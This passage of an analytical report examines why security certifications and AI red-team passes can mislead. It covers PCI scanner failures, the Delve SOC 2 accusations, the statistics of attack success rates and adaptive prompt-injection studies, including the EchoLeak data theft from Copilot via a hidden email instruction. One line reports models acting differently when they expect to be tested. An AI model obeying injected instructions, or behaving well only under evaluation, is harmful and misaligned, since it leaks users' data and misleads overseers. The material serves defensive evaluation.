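Selection can also make certified firms look worse. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2009) compared websites that displayed a privacy seal from TRUSTe with other sites, using separate data on which sites were safe to visit. Sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy. Edelman attributes this to the seal being easy to get and most valuable to sites that visitors had reason to distrust.

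Something similar could happen with security certificates. In DSIT's survey, 35% of Cyber Essentials users said they first got certified mainly because government contracts required it. Some of these firms may have had little interest in security until then. If they started out worse than average, a simple comparison would make the scheme look less effective than it is. The 92% figure suggests either that careful firms are the larger group or that the controls work very well, but we can't tell which from the figure alone.

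Whether certified firms tend to be careful or careless probably depends on how hard the certificate is to get. If assessors check the controls properly, careless firms have to improve or give up. If assessors accept almost any answer, careless firms can get the certificate as easily as careful ones, and may need it more. Buyers can therefore better judge what a certificate is worth if they know how many applicants fail.

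### Requirements with the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for requirements that are few, technical, easy to check and aimed at common attacks. Several studies by different researchers found fewer incidents at firms that close unnecessary ways into their systems, update their software quickly and replace unsupported products. It is also easy to see why these measures would work, so they very probably have some benefit. The size of that benefit is uncertain because none of the studies in Woods and Seymour's review was a randomised trial.

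There is much less evidence that broad requirements to manage security well reduce breaches. Gandal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Toftegaard, which found that ISO 27001 certification had mixed effects on technical security among Norwegian electricity grid operators. In DSIT's survey, 42% of the 53 organisations with an ISO 27001 certificate but no Cyber Essentials certificate said they met only some of the five basic controls. The sample is small, but it shows that an organisation can have a certified security management system and still lack basic protection.

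Part of the difference may be due to what researchers can measure. They can scan a company's public servers from outside, but they can't see how well its managers weigh risks, so good management may prevent many breaches without showing up in the data. IBM did find that breaches cost less at firms that had an incident response team or board oversight. Management standards may still be useful, even though their benefits are harder to demonstrate.

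Woods and Seymour oppose laws that mandate specific controls. They think such laws are unlikely to reduce risk, because how well a firm implements a control matters more than whether it has one. They also warn that requiring firms to fix every vulnerability within a set number of days would waste a lot of work, since attackers never use about 95% of them. They would prefer governments to help firms set priorities, as the US government does by publishing a list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit.

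This is a strong argument against requirements that a firm can meet by buying a product, but a weaker one against requirements that specify a result. A firm told to "use multi-factor authentication" can still overlook forgotten accounts. If the requirement is that nobody can reach an administrator's account from the internet with only a password, an assessor can test it by trying to log in. A rule on updates could likewise apply only to vulnerabilities on the public list, which an assessor could scan for. Under such requirements, the certificate would also cover how well a firm implemented its controls.

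None of these studies is about AI, but the distinction applies to the customer-service agent that gave away Salesforce records. A requirement to "evaluate the risk of disclosure" resembles the broad management requirements, for which there is little evidence. A requirement that the agent be able to open only the record of the customer it is serving is closer to a requirement to close unused ports. An assessor could check it by logging in as one customer and asking for another's data.

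## How certificates come to be issued to insecure systems

Many assessments never check directly whether a system leaks data. An insecure system can get a certificate because the standard doesn't require the right protection, because the test misses a flaw, or because the assessor has reasons to pass the client. Researchers have good direct evidence of gaps in standards and of weak tests. The evidence about assessors' motives is weaker, and the company facing the most serious accusations denies them.

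### Gaps in the standards

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed a security standard exactly and did nothing more. They chose three American standards: the tax authority's rules for protecting federal tax information, PCI DSS, and a standard for the computer systems of power-grid operators. Six researchers, with an average of 14 years' experience in security, read the tax rules line by line. Each noted every phrase that could lead to poor security, and the team kept an issue only if everyone agreed on it. Smaller groups of the researchers then read the other two standards.

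They found 148 issues. In 45 of them, following the text would itself make a breach possible. For example, the tax rules explain how to restore a system from backups after an attack but don't require anyone to check that the backups are clean, so technicians could reinstall the attacker's software along with the data. Another 76 were procedures with missing details, and 24 were ambiguous wording. The last three were rules that nobody could enforce, such as requirements for guards and badges that also applied to people working from home.

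The researchers then asked four compliance experts to assess 49 of the issues:

| Standard | Controls | Issues found | Issues assessed | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax information | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| PCI DSS | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| All | 1,239 | 148 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

"Confirmed" is stronger evidence in the first row than in the others, because the two experts who reviewed the tax rules worked for New York City's cyber-security agency and could look for each problem on the city's own network. The card and grid experts relied on what they had seen in their careers. The sample was also weighted towards high-risk issues, so the experts might have confirmed a smaller share of the other 99.

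A sensible organisation would avoid some of the 148 issues anyway. The New York experts rejected an issue about unprotected names of family members because the city encrypts whole tax records, although the rules don't require this. The grid expert, who had helped write the grid standards, pointed out that other standards in the series make up for some of the gaps. But he had also audited facilities that did only what the text required, and all four experts had seen auditors use these standards as line-by-line checklists. A city that left the names unprotected would pass such an audit just as New York would.

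One gap in PCI DSS matters especially for red teaming. The version that Stevens and colleagues read required companies to fix flaws found in penetration tests, which are simulated attacks on a network, but it set no deadline and made nobody responsible. A PCI assessor told the researchers that companies often delay these repairs, then assign one or two people to them full-time for the last 30 to 40 days before an inspection. A company could therefore leave a serious known flaw open for months and still pass.

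There was also no proper way to report a flaw in a standard. Researchers can have a software flaw listed in a public catalogue, but the organisations behind it replied that it doesn't cover compliance documents. The tax authority sent only automatic replies to nine attempts at contact over three months. The card industry's council was more receptive after a member organisation passed on the findings. The researchers heard that the next version of PCI DSS would apply to a company's whole network, not just the part that holds card data, which might have helped at Target.

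Without such a channel, standards can stay out of date for a long time. Almost half of the issues in the tax rules were in a section copied from a NIST catalogue of controls that NIST had since updated twice. That section still required staff to change their passwords at fixed intervals, although research had shown that this leads people to write their passwords down next to their computers.

A company whose red-teaming policy is to test against a particular edition of a list of attacks can follow the policy perfectly and never try anything attackers have invented since. Its results may improve as the list ages, because developers train their models to refuse well-known attacks. An auditor who sees the attack success rate fall from 20% to 5% over a year should therefore ask whether the testers used the same attacks both times.

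### Scanners that miss planted flaws

A good standard is of little use if the test can't detect violations. To measure how well such tests work, Rahaman, Wang and Yao built an online shop with 35 known flaws and asked six scanning services to certify it under PCI DSS (*Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, 2019). Auditors never visit most small merchants. These merchants fill in a questionnaire about their own security and pass a remote scan every three months, so the scan is the only outside check.

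A scanner could detect 29 of the 35 flaws from outside, and the card industry's rules required merchants to fix 26 of those before certification. The researchers ordered a first scan with every flaw in place, repaired only what the service insisted on, and ordered another scan to get the certificate. The resulting shop was close to the worst that each service would certify, and may be much less secure than a typical certified shop.

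| Service | Approved by the card industry's council | Price | Flaws found (of 29) | Flaws left in the certified shop | Found but not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | $2,190 a year | 21 | 7 | 0 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | $250 a year | 16 | 15 | 3 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | $2,995 and $495 a year | 17 | 18 | 7 |
| Scanner 6 | No | $59 a quarter | 16 | 20 | 7 |
| Scanner 3 | No | $67 a month | 7 | 25 | 4 |

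(Scanner 4 runs on Scanner 1's system, so the six services amount to five different tests. Scanner 1 charged six times as much for the same result.)

All six services certified a shop that still had major flaws. None of them found the two places in the login pages where an attacker could use SQL injection, the technique that had let thieves into Heartland more than ten years earlier, even though each scan sent the shop between about 24,000 and 147,000 requests. The best scanner sent 64,000, fewer than half as many as Scanners 1 and 4. That scanner reported one SQL injection flaw, but it was a false alarm about the page's currency selector. The researchers had to rewrite this harmless code to get their certificate, and both real injection flaws were still in the shop when they got it.

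The services also did not always require the shop to fix flaws they had found. All six noticed that the shop's database was open to the internet, which should have meant automatic failure, but only two demanded a repair. The other four listed it as a minor point and issued the certificate.

Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 unobtrusive checks on 1,203 real online shops, and 86% had at least one flaw that should have disqualified them. They assumed that most of the shops had certificates, because banks require them, but did not check. The 86% is better evidence of weak enforcement than of how many shops a thief could easily rob, because the flaws vary widely in severity. The most common, in 63% of shops, was loading scripts from other companies without checking them for tampering, which an attacker can exploit only by first altering a script. More worryingly, 14% of shops didn't redirect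 visitors to an encrypted connection, and 9% used remote-login software with known security holes.

The card industry's council tests scanning companies before approving them by having them scan a website where it has planted flaws. The council told the researchers that it keeps updating the site, since companies could otherwise learn where the flaws are. It also warns or removes scanning companies after complaints from their customers. Complaints probably expose annoying scanners more often than lenient ones, since a shop that got its certificate easily has little reason to complain.

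When an automated AI red-team test finds nothing, either the chatbot is safe or the scanner is poor. A buyer could check the scanner by first trying it on a chatbot with planted flaws, such as one that reveals other customers' records when an uploaded document contains a hidden instruction to do so. The number of attacks in the report is a poor substitute for this check, as the example of the 147,000 requests shows. A chatbot can also pass despite flaws that the scanner has found if the pass mark allows them, as ai-blackteam's pass marks do.

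### When both the standard and the test are weak

Certified smart-device apps show how a vague standard and a weak test can reinforce each other. In *"Belt and suspenders" or "just red tape"?*, Mandal, Ami and colleagues examined 11 Android apps for controlling devices such as security cameras. All 11 had certificates from ioXt, an industry alliance that also maintains the standard. The researchers took the apps' code apart and searched it by hand for ten well-known encryption mistakes.

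Researchers found 35 serious flaws in 9 of the 11 certified apps. One app accepted any server's credentials when a user logged in, so an attacker who intercepted the connection might steal the password and take over all the user's devices. The researchers did not test whether anyone could exploit the flaws in practice. They also found 22 flaws in 8 of 11 comparable apps without certificates. There is no sign that certification made the apps better, though the samples are too small to show that certified apps are worse.

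One flaw seemed to be hidden on purpose. It was in the app of Tuya, whose tools more than 580,000 developers use to build smart-device products. The app assembled the name of a weak encryption method letter by letter, from code that displayed the name of a stronger one. Mandal and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to evade compliance checks. Tuya marked their reports "ignored" without explanation. Three automated tools raised 772 alarms about the 11 apps, but together caught only 22 of the 35 flaws and missed the disguised one.

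Yet the researchers could not be certain that any of these apps violated the ioXt standard. The standard required developers to encrypt network traffic "where possible" and testers to reject apps that requested "excessive" permissions, without defining either term. A laboratory could have found every flaw and still issued the certificates in good faith. Even with clearer wording, a laboratory that relied on the three tools would have missed at least 13 of the flaws. A company has the same two problems if its policy requires AI red teaming "where appropriate" and it relies on an untested scanner.

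### Who pays the assessor

The company that wants a certificate usually chooses and pays the assessor. The customers who rely on the certificate have no part in the transaction, though they have the most to lose if the assessor is careless. Mandal and colleagues argue that this arrangement leads product makers to look for the fastest route to a certificate. Laboratories have little reason to resist, because they are licensed for following proper procedures rather than for finding flaws. Rahaman and colleagues suspect that a scanning company could earn more by being less strict, since merchants who keep failing may go elsewhere.

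This argument is plausible, but neither study measured how assessors respond to money. The strictest service in the scanning experiment was one of the more expensive ones and still had customers. Some companies want to know about their flaws, and an assessor with a reputation for rigour can charge for it. Accountants who sign SOC 2 reports can also lose their licences for breaking their profession's rules, at least if someone checks their work.

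For many companies, though, the main value of a certificate is that it lets them sell to large customers. *While tech week talks AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the compliance company Scytale advertised at New York's Tech Week in June 2026 with billboards and an LED truck. The message was that your prospective customer has just asked for a SOC 2 report and you don't have one. The campaign doesn't show how many sales companies lose, but Scytale evidently expects the fear of losing a sale to persuade buyers more than the fear of a breach.

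The prices help explain why speed matters so much. An anonymous poster claims to work for a former client of Delve, a start-up that sells compliance software (deepdelver, 2026). According to the post, Delve first asked $15,000 for SOC 2, then cut the price to $6,000 and included ISO 27001 and a 200-hour penetration test after the client mentioned a competitor. If the SOC 2 report would win the client a contract worth $100,000 a year, each month of delay would cost it about $8,300 in revenue, more than the whole package. A thorough audit that took three months longer would be a bad deal even if it were free, unless it prevented an expensive breach.

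Many people in the industry think this has gone too far. *87% of cybersecurity managers say quick compliance programs are actually increasing risk* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports on a survey with that result, though the survey measures opinions, not breaches. RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the market to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the fraud at its client Enron. RISCPoint works in compliance and would benefit if buyers lost faith in cheaper reports, but the comparison is reasonable because Arthur Andersen was supposed to protect Enron's investors while Enron paid its fees.

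### The accusations against Delve

Delve, founded in 2023, promised to get companies through SOC 2 and similar audits in days instead of months. It raised $32 million in July 2025. That December, someone emailed several hundred of its clients, pointing them to a public spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports and claiming that Delve had been writing the auditors' conclusions itself. In a message that deepdelver reproduces, Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, confirmed that human error had made the spreadsheet public, but he called the claims about the audits false and assured clients that their reports were valid.

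In March 2026 deepdelver published the accusation in detail, along with the leaked files. The files include 494 SOC 2 reports, and 493 of them (99.8%) contain the same sentence about security software. That percentage measures how many reports share the sentence, not how similar the reports are. The shared sentence is weak evidence of fraud, because honest auditors and their clients use templates too.

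The test results are harder to explain. According to deepdelver, 259 of the reports cover a period of about three months, and all 259 give the same results in the same words. Each report states that the auditor could not test how the company responds to security incidents because "there no security incidents reported", with the verb missing. Each also states that no customer left during the period. If each company had a 95% chance of keeping all its customers for three months, the chance that all 259 did would be about one in 600,000 (0.95²⁵⁹). Even at 99% each, it would be only 7%.

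Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. Templates can explain why companies describe their security in the same words, but not why their tests have the same results. A more convincing defence would be that the leaked files were drafts, and that the auditors replaced the standard results after doing their work. But deepdelver compared some drafts with the final reports clients had published, and claims that the only difference was the auditor's signature. Anyone with the files can check this, so the accusation is more credible than most anonymous posts. However, the files can't show what evidence the auditors looked at before they signed, and deepdelver is a dissatisfied customer whose company lost sales.

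In the post, deepdelver admits that the company, a Delve customer, adopted Delve's ready-made policies although its staff knew they were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. According to the post, Delve also supplied minutes of board meetings that never took place. If this is true, it is policy-practice decoupling, and both Delve and its customer benefited from it for a while.

This ended when some of the company's prospective customers asked for its penetration test and latest risk assessment, deepdelver writes, although many large firms never looked at the SOC 2 report. The company had only an automated scan, not a penetration test, and it lost several deals while it tried to catch up. A lenient assessor is therefore less attractive when buyers ask for the evidence behind the certificate.

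Compliance software may add another conflict of interest. A company that hires an auditor directly is one client among many, but if a software vendor recommends the auditor to all its customers, the auditor could lose hundreds of clients by being too strict with a few. deepdelver claims that more than 99% of Delve's clients went through one of two audit firms in the six months before the investigation. This would give the firms a strong reason to keep Delve happy, though it doesn't prove they approved anything improperly.

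In the following weeks, Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory. Hills, writing for the news site Villpress in April 2026, reports that Y Combinator's chief executive said the programme had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar confirmed the split, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a university website's summary of TechCrunch's reporting. The investor Insight Partners deleted posts about its investment and later restored the main one. Inc. reports that several clients, including the AI company Lovable, announced that they were moving to competitors. These events show that Delve lost the confidence of people who knew it well. They may have had better evidence than the public, or they may just have wanted to avoid the scandal.

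In March 2026, attackers put malware that steals passwords and keys into some versions of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects other software to many language models. The attack is weak evidence against Delve, although critics often cite it because LiteLLM was a Delve client. Delve had hundreds of clients, and attackers would probably have hit some of them whoever had done the audits. A careful auditor might also have missed the weakness, as several auditors did at Heartland. To blame the certificate, critics would need to show which control should have stopped the malware and whether the auditor reported testing it.

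### Choosing a lenient red team

Companies can shop for a lenient AI red team even more easily than for a lenient auditor. No professional body licenses red teamers or can bar them from practice, and vendors count successful attacks in different ways. A company can therefore try several vendors and show its customers only the most favorable report.

Suppose a flawed chatbot has a 30% chance of passing any one vendor's test. If the results are independent, a company that tries five vendors has an 83% chance of getting at least one pass (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). The vendors would probably miss some of the same flaws, which would make the chance smaller. But the company could also repeat one vendor's test until the chatbot passes, since its responses vary.

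Even if all five vendors did their work properly and reported exactly what they found, the customer would still see a misleading result, because the company chose which report to show. Customers could protect themselves by asking how many tests the company commissioned in the past year and requesting all the results, or by choosing the tester themselves.

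## What a passed red-team test says about a deployed AI system

An AI system can be unsafe even if one capable, honest red team finds no successful attack and every customer gets the full report. In *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, Singh (2026) imagines a company assistant that passes its security review with its certificates in order and nothing odd in its answers to the test prompts. Weeks later, an employee gets it to reveal its entire system prompt (the operator's hidden instructions) in a casual conversation.

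A password rule is much easier to check than a chatbot's behavior. If a login page is supposed to reject passwords of fewer than 12 characters, an assessor can try one with 11. If the page rejects it, it will reject any other 11-character password until someone changes the setting. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt can differ, as they did in the Singapore exercise, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. An attacker can also learn from a chatbot's refusal and reword the next attempt, which wouldn't help them get a short password accepted.

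*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports this variation in attacks from a public competition in which 464 people targeted 13 models. Participants hid instructions in the emails, web pages and code that simulated agents had to read. The organisers later repeated some of the successful attacks on the same models, and many failed, though at least half worked again on the Claude and GPT models.

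The system changes too. When the organisers ran the same 2,679 attacks on two versions of Gemini, 45% succeeded on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Companies also switch to smaller models to save money, and these can be easier to attack. In the competition, 1.3% of attempts succeeded on Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.5% on the larger Claude Opus 4.5. A new system prompt or tool can also change the result.

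### How risk grows with the number of tries

Attackers can keep trying, so they may eventually succeed even when the attack success rate (the share of attempts that succeed) is low. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success rate per try | Chance of a success in 10 tries | In 100 tries | In 500 tries |
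|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 39% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 99.3% |
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% |

If 1% of attack prompts succeed against a company's system, the company should expect a determined attacker to succeed, because a simple script can send 500 prompts. The company can reduce this risk without changing the model by limiting how many prompts each user may send.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested the effect of repeating 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. When they sent each request once, a judge model that looked for specific and convincing answers counted no successes. When they sent each request 100 times, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. A rough check by hand put the figure at about 42%.

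The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of success, which is rarely true. In the competition, participants made about 12,000 attempts to get Claude Opus 4.5 to carry out 37 harmful actions, and 0.5% succeeded. If each action had had the same 0.5% chance and an equal share of the attempts, about 30 of the 37 would have happened at least once (1 − 0.995³²⁴ ≈ 0.80), but only 13 did. Opus seems to have had some weak spots and resisted well elsewhere, although participants may also have put more effort into some actions than others. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) lets the success probability vary from one request to the next. A list of the 13 actions is more useful than the 0.5% average to a company that wants to fix its product.

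The formula also leaves out the advantage attackers gain by learning. Successes in the competition grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas. Against several models, successes came faster after a few thousand attempts, perhaps because someone had found a strategy that others could reuse.

Some researchers count successes more strictly. *The Great Pretender* (2026) examines a rule under which an attack counts only if it works on every try. If an attack has a 50% chance each time, the chance of at least one success in ten tries is 99.9%, but the chance of ten successes is only 0.1%. The strict rule is useful for measuring how dependable an attack is, but a single success is enough to leak customer records.

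### What a clean result can prove

A tester who sees no successful attacks can still put an upper limit on the success rate. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate were 1%, this would happen only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit after n attempts with no successes is about 3/n.

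If a test puts an attack's success rate at no more than 1%, an attacker with 100 tries could still have up to a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that this chance is below 5%, the tester would need to see about 5,800 attempts fail in a row.

The limit also applies only to attacks like those in the test. If the tester sent one prompt 300 times, the result covers only that prompt. If the tester used 300 prompts from an old list, the result covers only attackers who use old lists.

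The rule of three also holds only if the judge catches every success. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with human verdicts on 596 responses. Three general-purpose models caught between 6% and 65% of the responses that people had judged to be successful attacks. At those rates, 300 tries with no flagged success limit the true success rate to about 1.5% if the judge catches 65% of successes, but only to about 17% (0.01 ÷ 0.06) if it catches 6%. A classifier built for the task caught 97%, but about one in six of its alarms was false.

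### Why success rates from different tests are hard to compare

Two chatbots may have different attack success rates only because their tests used different attacks, judges or numbers of tries. Published research shows how large these effects can be.

The competition shows how much a red-team result depends on the choice of attacks. None of the selected attacks that had worked on Qwen3 also worked on Claude Opus 4.5, whereas those that had worked on Opus succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. The organisers published 95 attacks that had beaten Qwen3 but no closed model. This was responsible, because it gave real attackers little help, but a company that tested a Claude-based product with the public set would probably see an attack success rate near zero, because the set excludes every attack that worked on Claude.

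Badly chosen requests can also make a model look less safe than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed ten requests used to test whether two GPT models could be made to help with political activities that OpenAI prohibits. The reported success rate was more than 80%, but only one of the requests clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so answering those two was not a safety failure.

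The judge can matter even more than the attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates harmful requests into less widely spoken languages. Its success rate was 96.0% under a judge that only looked for words of refusal, and 2.7% under the judge model. Many of the "successes" did not answer the request. In 31 of 50 responses that the researchers read from one target model, the model had only translated the request back into English.

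Using the same judge for both products doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both really fail half the time, with a judge that is right about 80% of the responses from each. The first system scores 46% and the second 60%. The difference arises because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes. Their figures imply that it catches 76% of the real successes against the first system and raises false alarms on 16% of the failed attacks. For the second system, it catches 90% and raises false alarms on 30%:

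- First system: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%
- Second system: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

A buyer would choose the first system even though neither is safer. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each system, which in practice means people have to check a sample of responses from both.

The number of tries can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined, a new attack had succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries at each, while an established attack had succeeded on 31% with a single try at each. With 392 tries, a request that succeeds on 1% of tries will succeed at least once in 98% of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues also repeated harmful requests up to 50 times with no attack at all, at a setting that makes the model's answers unusually random, and 83% eventually succeeded. The best of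 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, though with a slightly different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues reversed a ranking in a similar way. One attack beat another by 64% to 32% when it could generate up to 25 answers per request and the other could generate only one. When both could generate up to five, the first attack lost by 16% to 66%. The researchers had also changed how the first attack searched for a good prompt, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

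### Attackers who adjust to the defence

A fixed list of attacks is cheap to run and easy to repeat, which makes it attractive for a compliance report, but real attackers aren't limited to the list. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), whose contributors included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. For most of these defences, the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. Even against PIGuard, a filter for detecting injected instructions and one of the more resistant defences, 71% of the attacks succeeded.

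The researchers had a lot of computing power and, when they attacked filters, could see the filter's confidence score for each verdict. Many criminals lack these advantages. But even without knowing how a defence called MELON worked, the researchers defeated it 76% of the time, compared with 95% when they did know.

They also ran a contest with more than 500 human attackers. The humans broke every scenario in a selection used for comparison, while an automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison favors the humans, since a scenario counted as broken if any participant broke it, but it is still a reason not to rely on automated tests alone.

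Nasr and colleagues see some value in the filters because they stop unsophisticated attacks. That may be enough for a system that can do little harm.

*AutoDojo* (2026) tested ten defences with an adaptive attack that was much cheaper to run. One of them, the PIGuard filter, had blocked every attack on a fixed list but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. Across different tests, PIGuard has let through 0%, 28% or 71% of attacks. A buyer who saw only the 0% figure would have been badly misled, though the attacker's effort may not explain the whole difference, because the underlying models and test conditions also differed.

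*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine differently defended systems, improving its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that did not fail was a check in ordinary program code, which inspected each response before the user saw it and let no secret through in 15,000 attacks.

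This is encouraging, because an attacker can't talk ordinary code into making an exception. But the test may have suited the method, because a program can easily search for a secret it has been given in advance. A leaked customer record is harder to recognise, because the same record is a correct answer for one customer and a leak for another. The program would also have to check who is asking.

*AutoDojo* also found that some defences in the software around the model gave real protection. But *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that developers mostly test these newer defences on fixed lists of attacks, as they did the older defences that later failed. It calls current confidence in the newer defences premature.

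*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these studies, tests how much the attacker's skill matters. Teams of AI agents attacked seven models in 100 simulated tasks, hiding instructions in the data that a tool returned to try to make the model take an action the user hadn't asked for. Most people would have called Google's Gemini 4 Argon secure by then, since attacks devised by humans in the public competition succeeded less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models.

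When an older model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, wrote the attacks, Gemini 4 Argon resisted them in all 100 tasks, with up to 150 tries at each. If those tries, as many as 15,000 in total, were independent, the rule of three would put the upper limit on the success rate at 0.02%. The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon write the attacks, and it broke 13 of the 100 tasks within 150 tries each and 34 within the full budget of 320. The first result was correct, but it applied only to weaker attackers.

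This study's results look worse than they would be in practice, because the researchers had switched off the defences that Google adds around its models and the unwanted actions weren't necessarily harmful. A model might follow a hidden instruction to record someone's blood pressure but refuse one to empty a bank account.

The table compares each defence's results against fixed or weaker attacks with its results against adaptive or stronger ones. The rows come from different tests, so they show how much each defence's performance dropped but not which defence is best.

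| Defence or model | Fixed or weaker attack | Adaptive or stronger attack | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request after outside text) | As low as 1% | Over 95% | Nasr and colleagues |
| MetaSecAlign (a model trained to resist injection) | 2% | 96% | Nasr and colleagues |
| PIGuard (a filter) | 0% | 28% | *AutoDojo* |
| Gemini 4 Argon without product defences | 0% | 34% | Kurakin and colleagues |

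A company can't know how skilled its future attackers will be. Attackers will be able to use better models as they come out, but a test report gives only the result from when the test was run. Testers can at least record which model wrote the attacks and how many tries it had, so that readers can tell when the test has become too easy.

### From the model to the deployed system

Drawing on its work on more than 100 products, Microsoft's red team advises companies that build a chatbot on someone else's model not to rely on the model developer's test results. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) explains that applications built on the same model can be vulnerable to very different attacks. In one operation, the team combined several prompt injections with a product's ability to run code and extracted private user data. The same model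 could not have leaked the data in this way without the ability to run code.

The consequences of a failure also depend on the application, so Bullwinkel and colleagues start from the harm a product could do and work backwards to the attacks that might cause it. They describe cases and don't count how often tests of the model missed a flaw in the product, but their explanation is convincing because a test can't expose a weakness in a component it doesn't include.

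A model's poor result doesn't carry over to the deployed system either. Kurakin and colleagues also attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with all of Google's product defences switched on, and broke 6 of 80 tasks with 25 tries at each. In the main experiment, with the defences off, the same attacking model had broken about 89% of the tasks. That experiment used different tasks and allowed up to 150 tries, so the defences don't explain the whole difference, but they probably helped.

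A flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a company's emails and files, illustrates the gap between model and system. In January 2025 researchers at Aim Security found that an outsider could steal confidential data by sending an employee a single email. The attack would work once the employee later asked Copilot a question, even if they never clicked on anything. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government database of security flaws, rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft fixed it by May 2025 and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

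*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that several parts of the product had to fail for the attack to work. A filter missed the instructions hidden in the email. Copilot then put the outsider's text alongside internal documents, a second filter failed to catch an unusual kind of link in the answer, and the chat window loaded content automatically through a trusted Microsoft service. A test of the model alone might have shown that it followed hidden instructions, but it could not have shown that the chat window would send the data out.

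Reddy and Gujral map the steps of the attack to five different OWASP categories. A team that tested those categories one at a time might have found each weakness tolerable because another safeguard was in place. For instance, the link alone would have required the employee to click, and the browser's restrictions stopped the chat window from loading content directly from an unknown site. The danger became clear only when someone attacked the whole product and got past each safeguard in turn. A report could therefore have correctly recorded a pass in all five categories even though the product was vulnerable to the full attack.

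Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers, which protected everyone quickly and required nothing from customers. As a result, a customer who had tested Copilot in April 2025 was using a different system by June, possibly without knowing it. This change fixed a vulnerability, but a vendor can also introduce a new one with as little notice.

Models can also act on how they expect a test to score them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside evaluator's report on OpenAI's agents, documents this. Good behaviour in a test may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

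### How much a pass can support

A failed red-team test is stronger evidence than a passed one, because a single reproducible leak shows that the system has a flaw, while finding none may mean either that the system is secure or that the testers stopped too early. Nasr and colleagues conclude that no test can prove a defence robust, and that the best an evaluator can do is try as hard as possible to break it without succeeding.

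A pass is still useful, especially if the testers tried hard. If a serious attempt fails, an attacker of similar skill will probably need more time, a better model or a new idea to succeed, and some attackers will look for an easier target instead. But readers can judge how hard an attack would be only if the report describes the testers' effort.

After the customer-service agent that gave away Salesforce records was repaired, a useful test report might state that the version in use on 1 March, with permission to read order records, leaked nothing in 3,000 varied attempts. It would also state that two testers worked for two weeks, knew the defences and adapted their attacks to them, and that people checked a sample of the judge's verdicts. If the attempts were independent, the success rate for attacks of this kind would be below about 0.1%. The report would support the claim that this version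 of the agent resisted these attacks from testers who put in this much effort. It would not cover a better-equipped attacker, or the agent in April after the company has connected it to customers' invoices.

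## How red teams work when the aim is to satisfy a regulator

How hard testers try depends partly on what their employer wants from the test. A company that mainly wants to satisfy a regulator may prefer a short test with a predictable result, while one that wants to find its flaws has reason to give its red team time and freedom. The most direct evidence comes from Ren and colleagues, who asked 17 interviewees in China about their daily work and managers.

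### Interviews with red teamers in China

Red teaming usually came late. Eleven interviewees described tests that began only after developers had built the software, and four described tests just before release. A serious finding is unwelcome by then, because fixing a flaw in the basic design means redoing finished work and delaying the launch. This is mainly means-ends decoupling, because the company runs the test too late for the results to change much.

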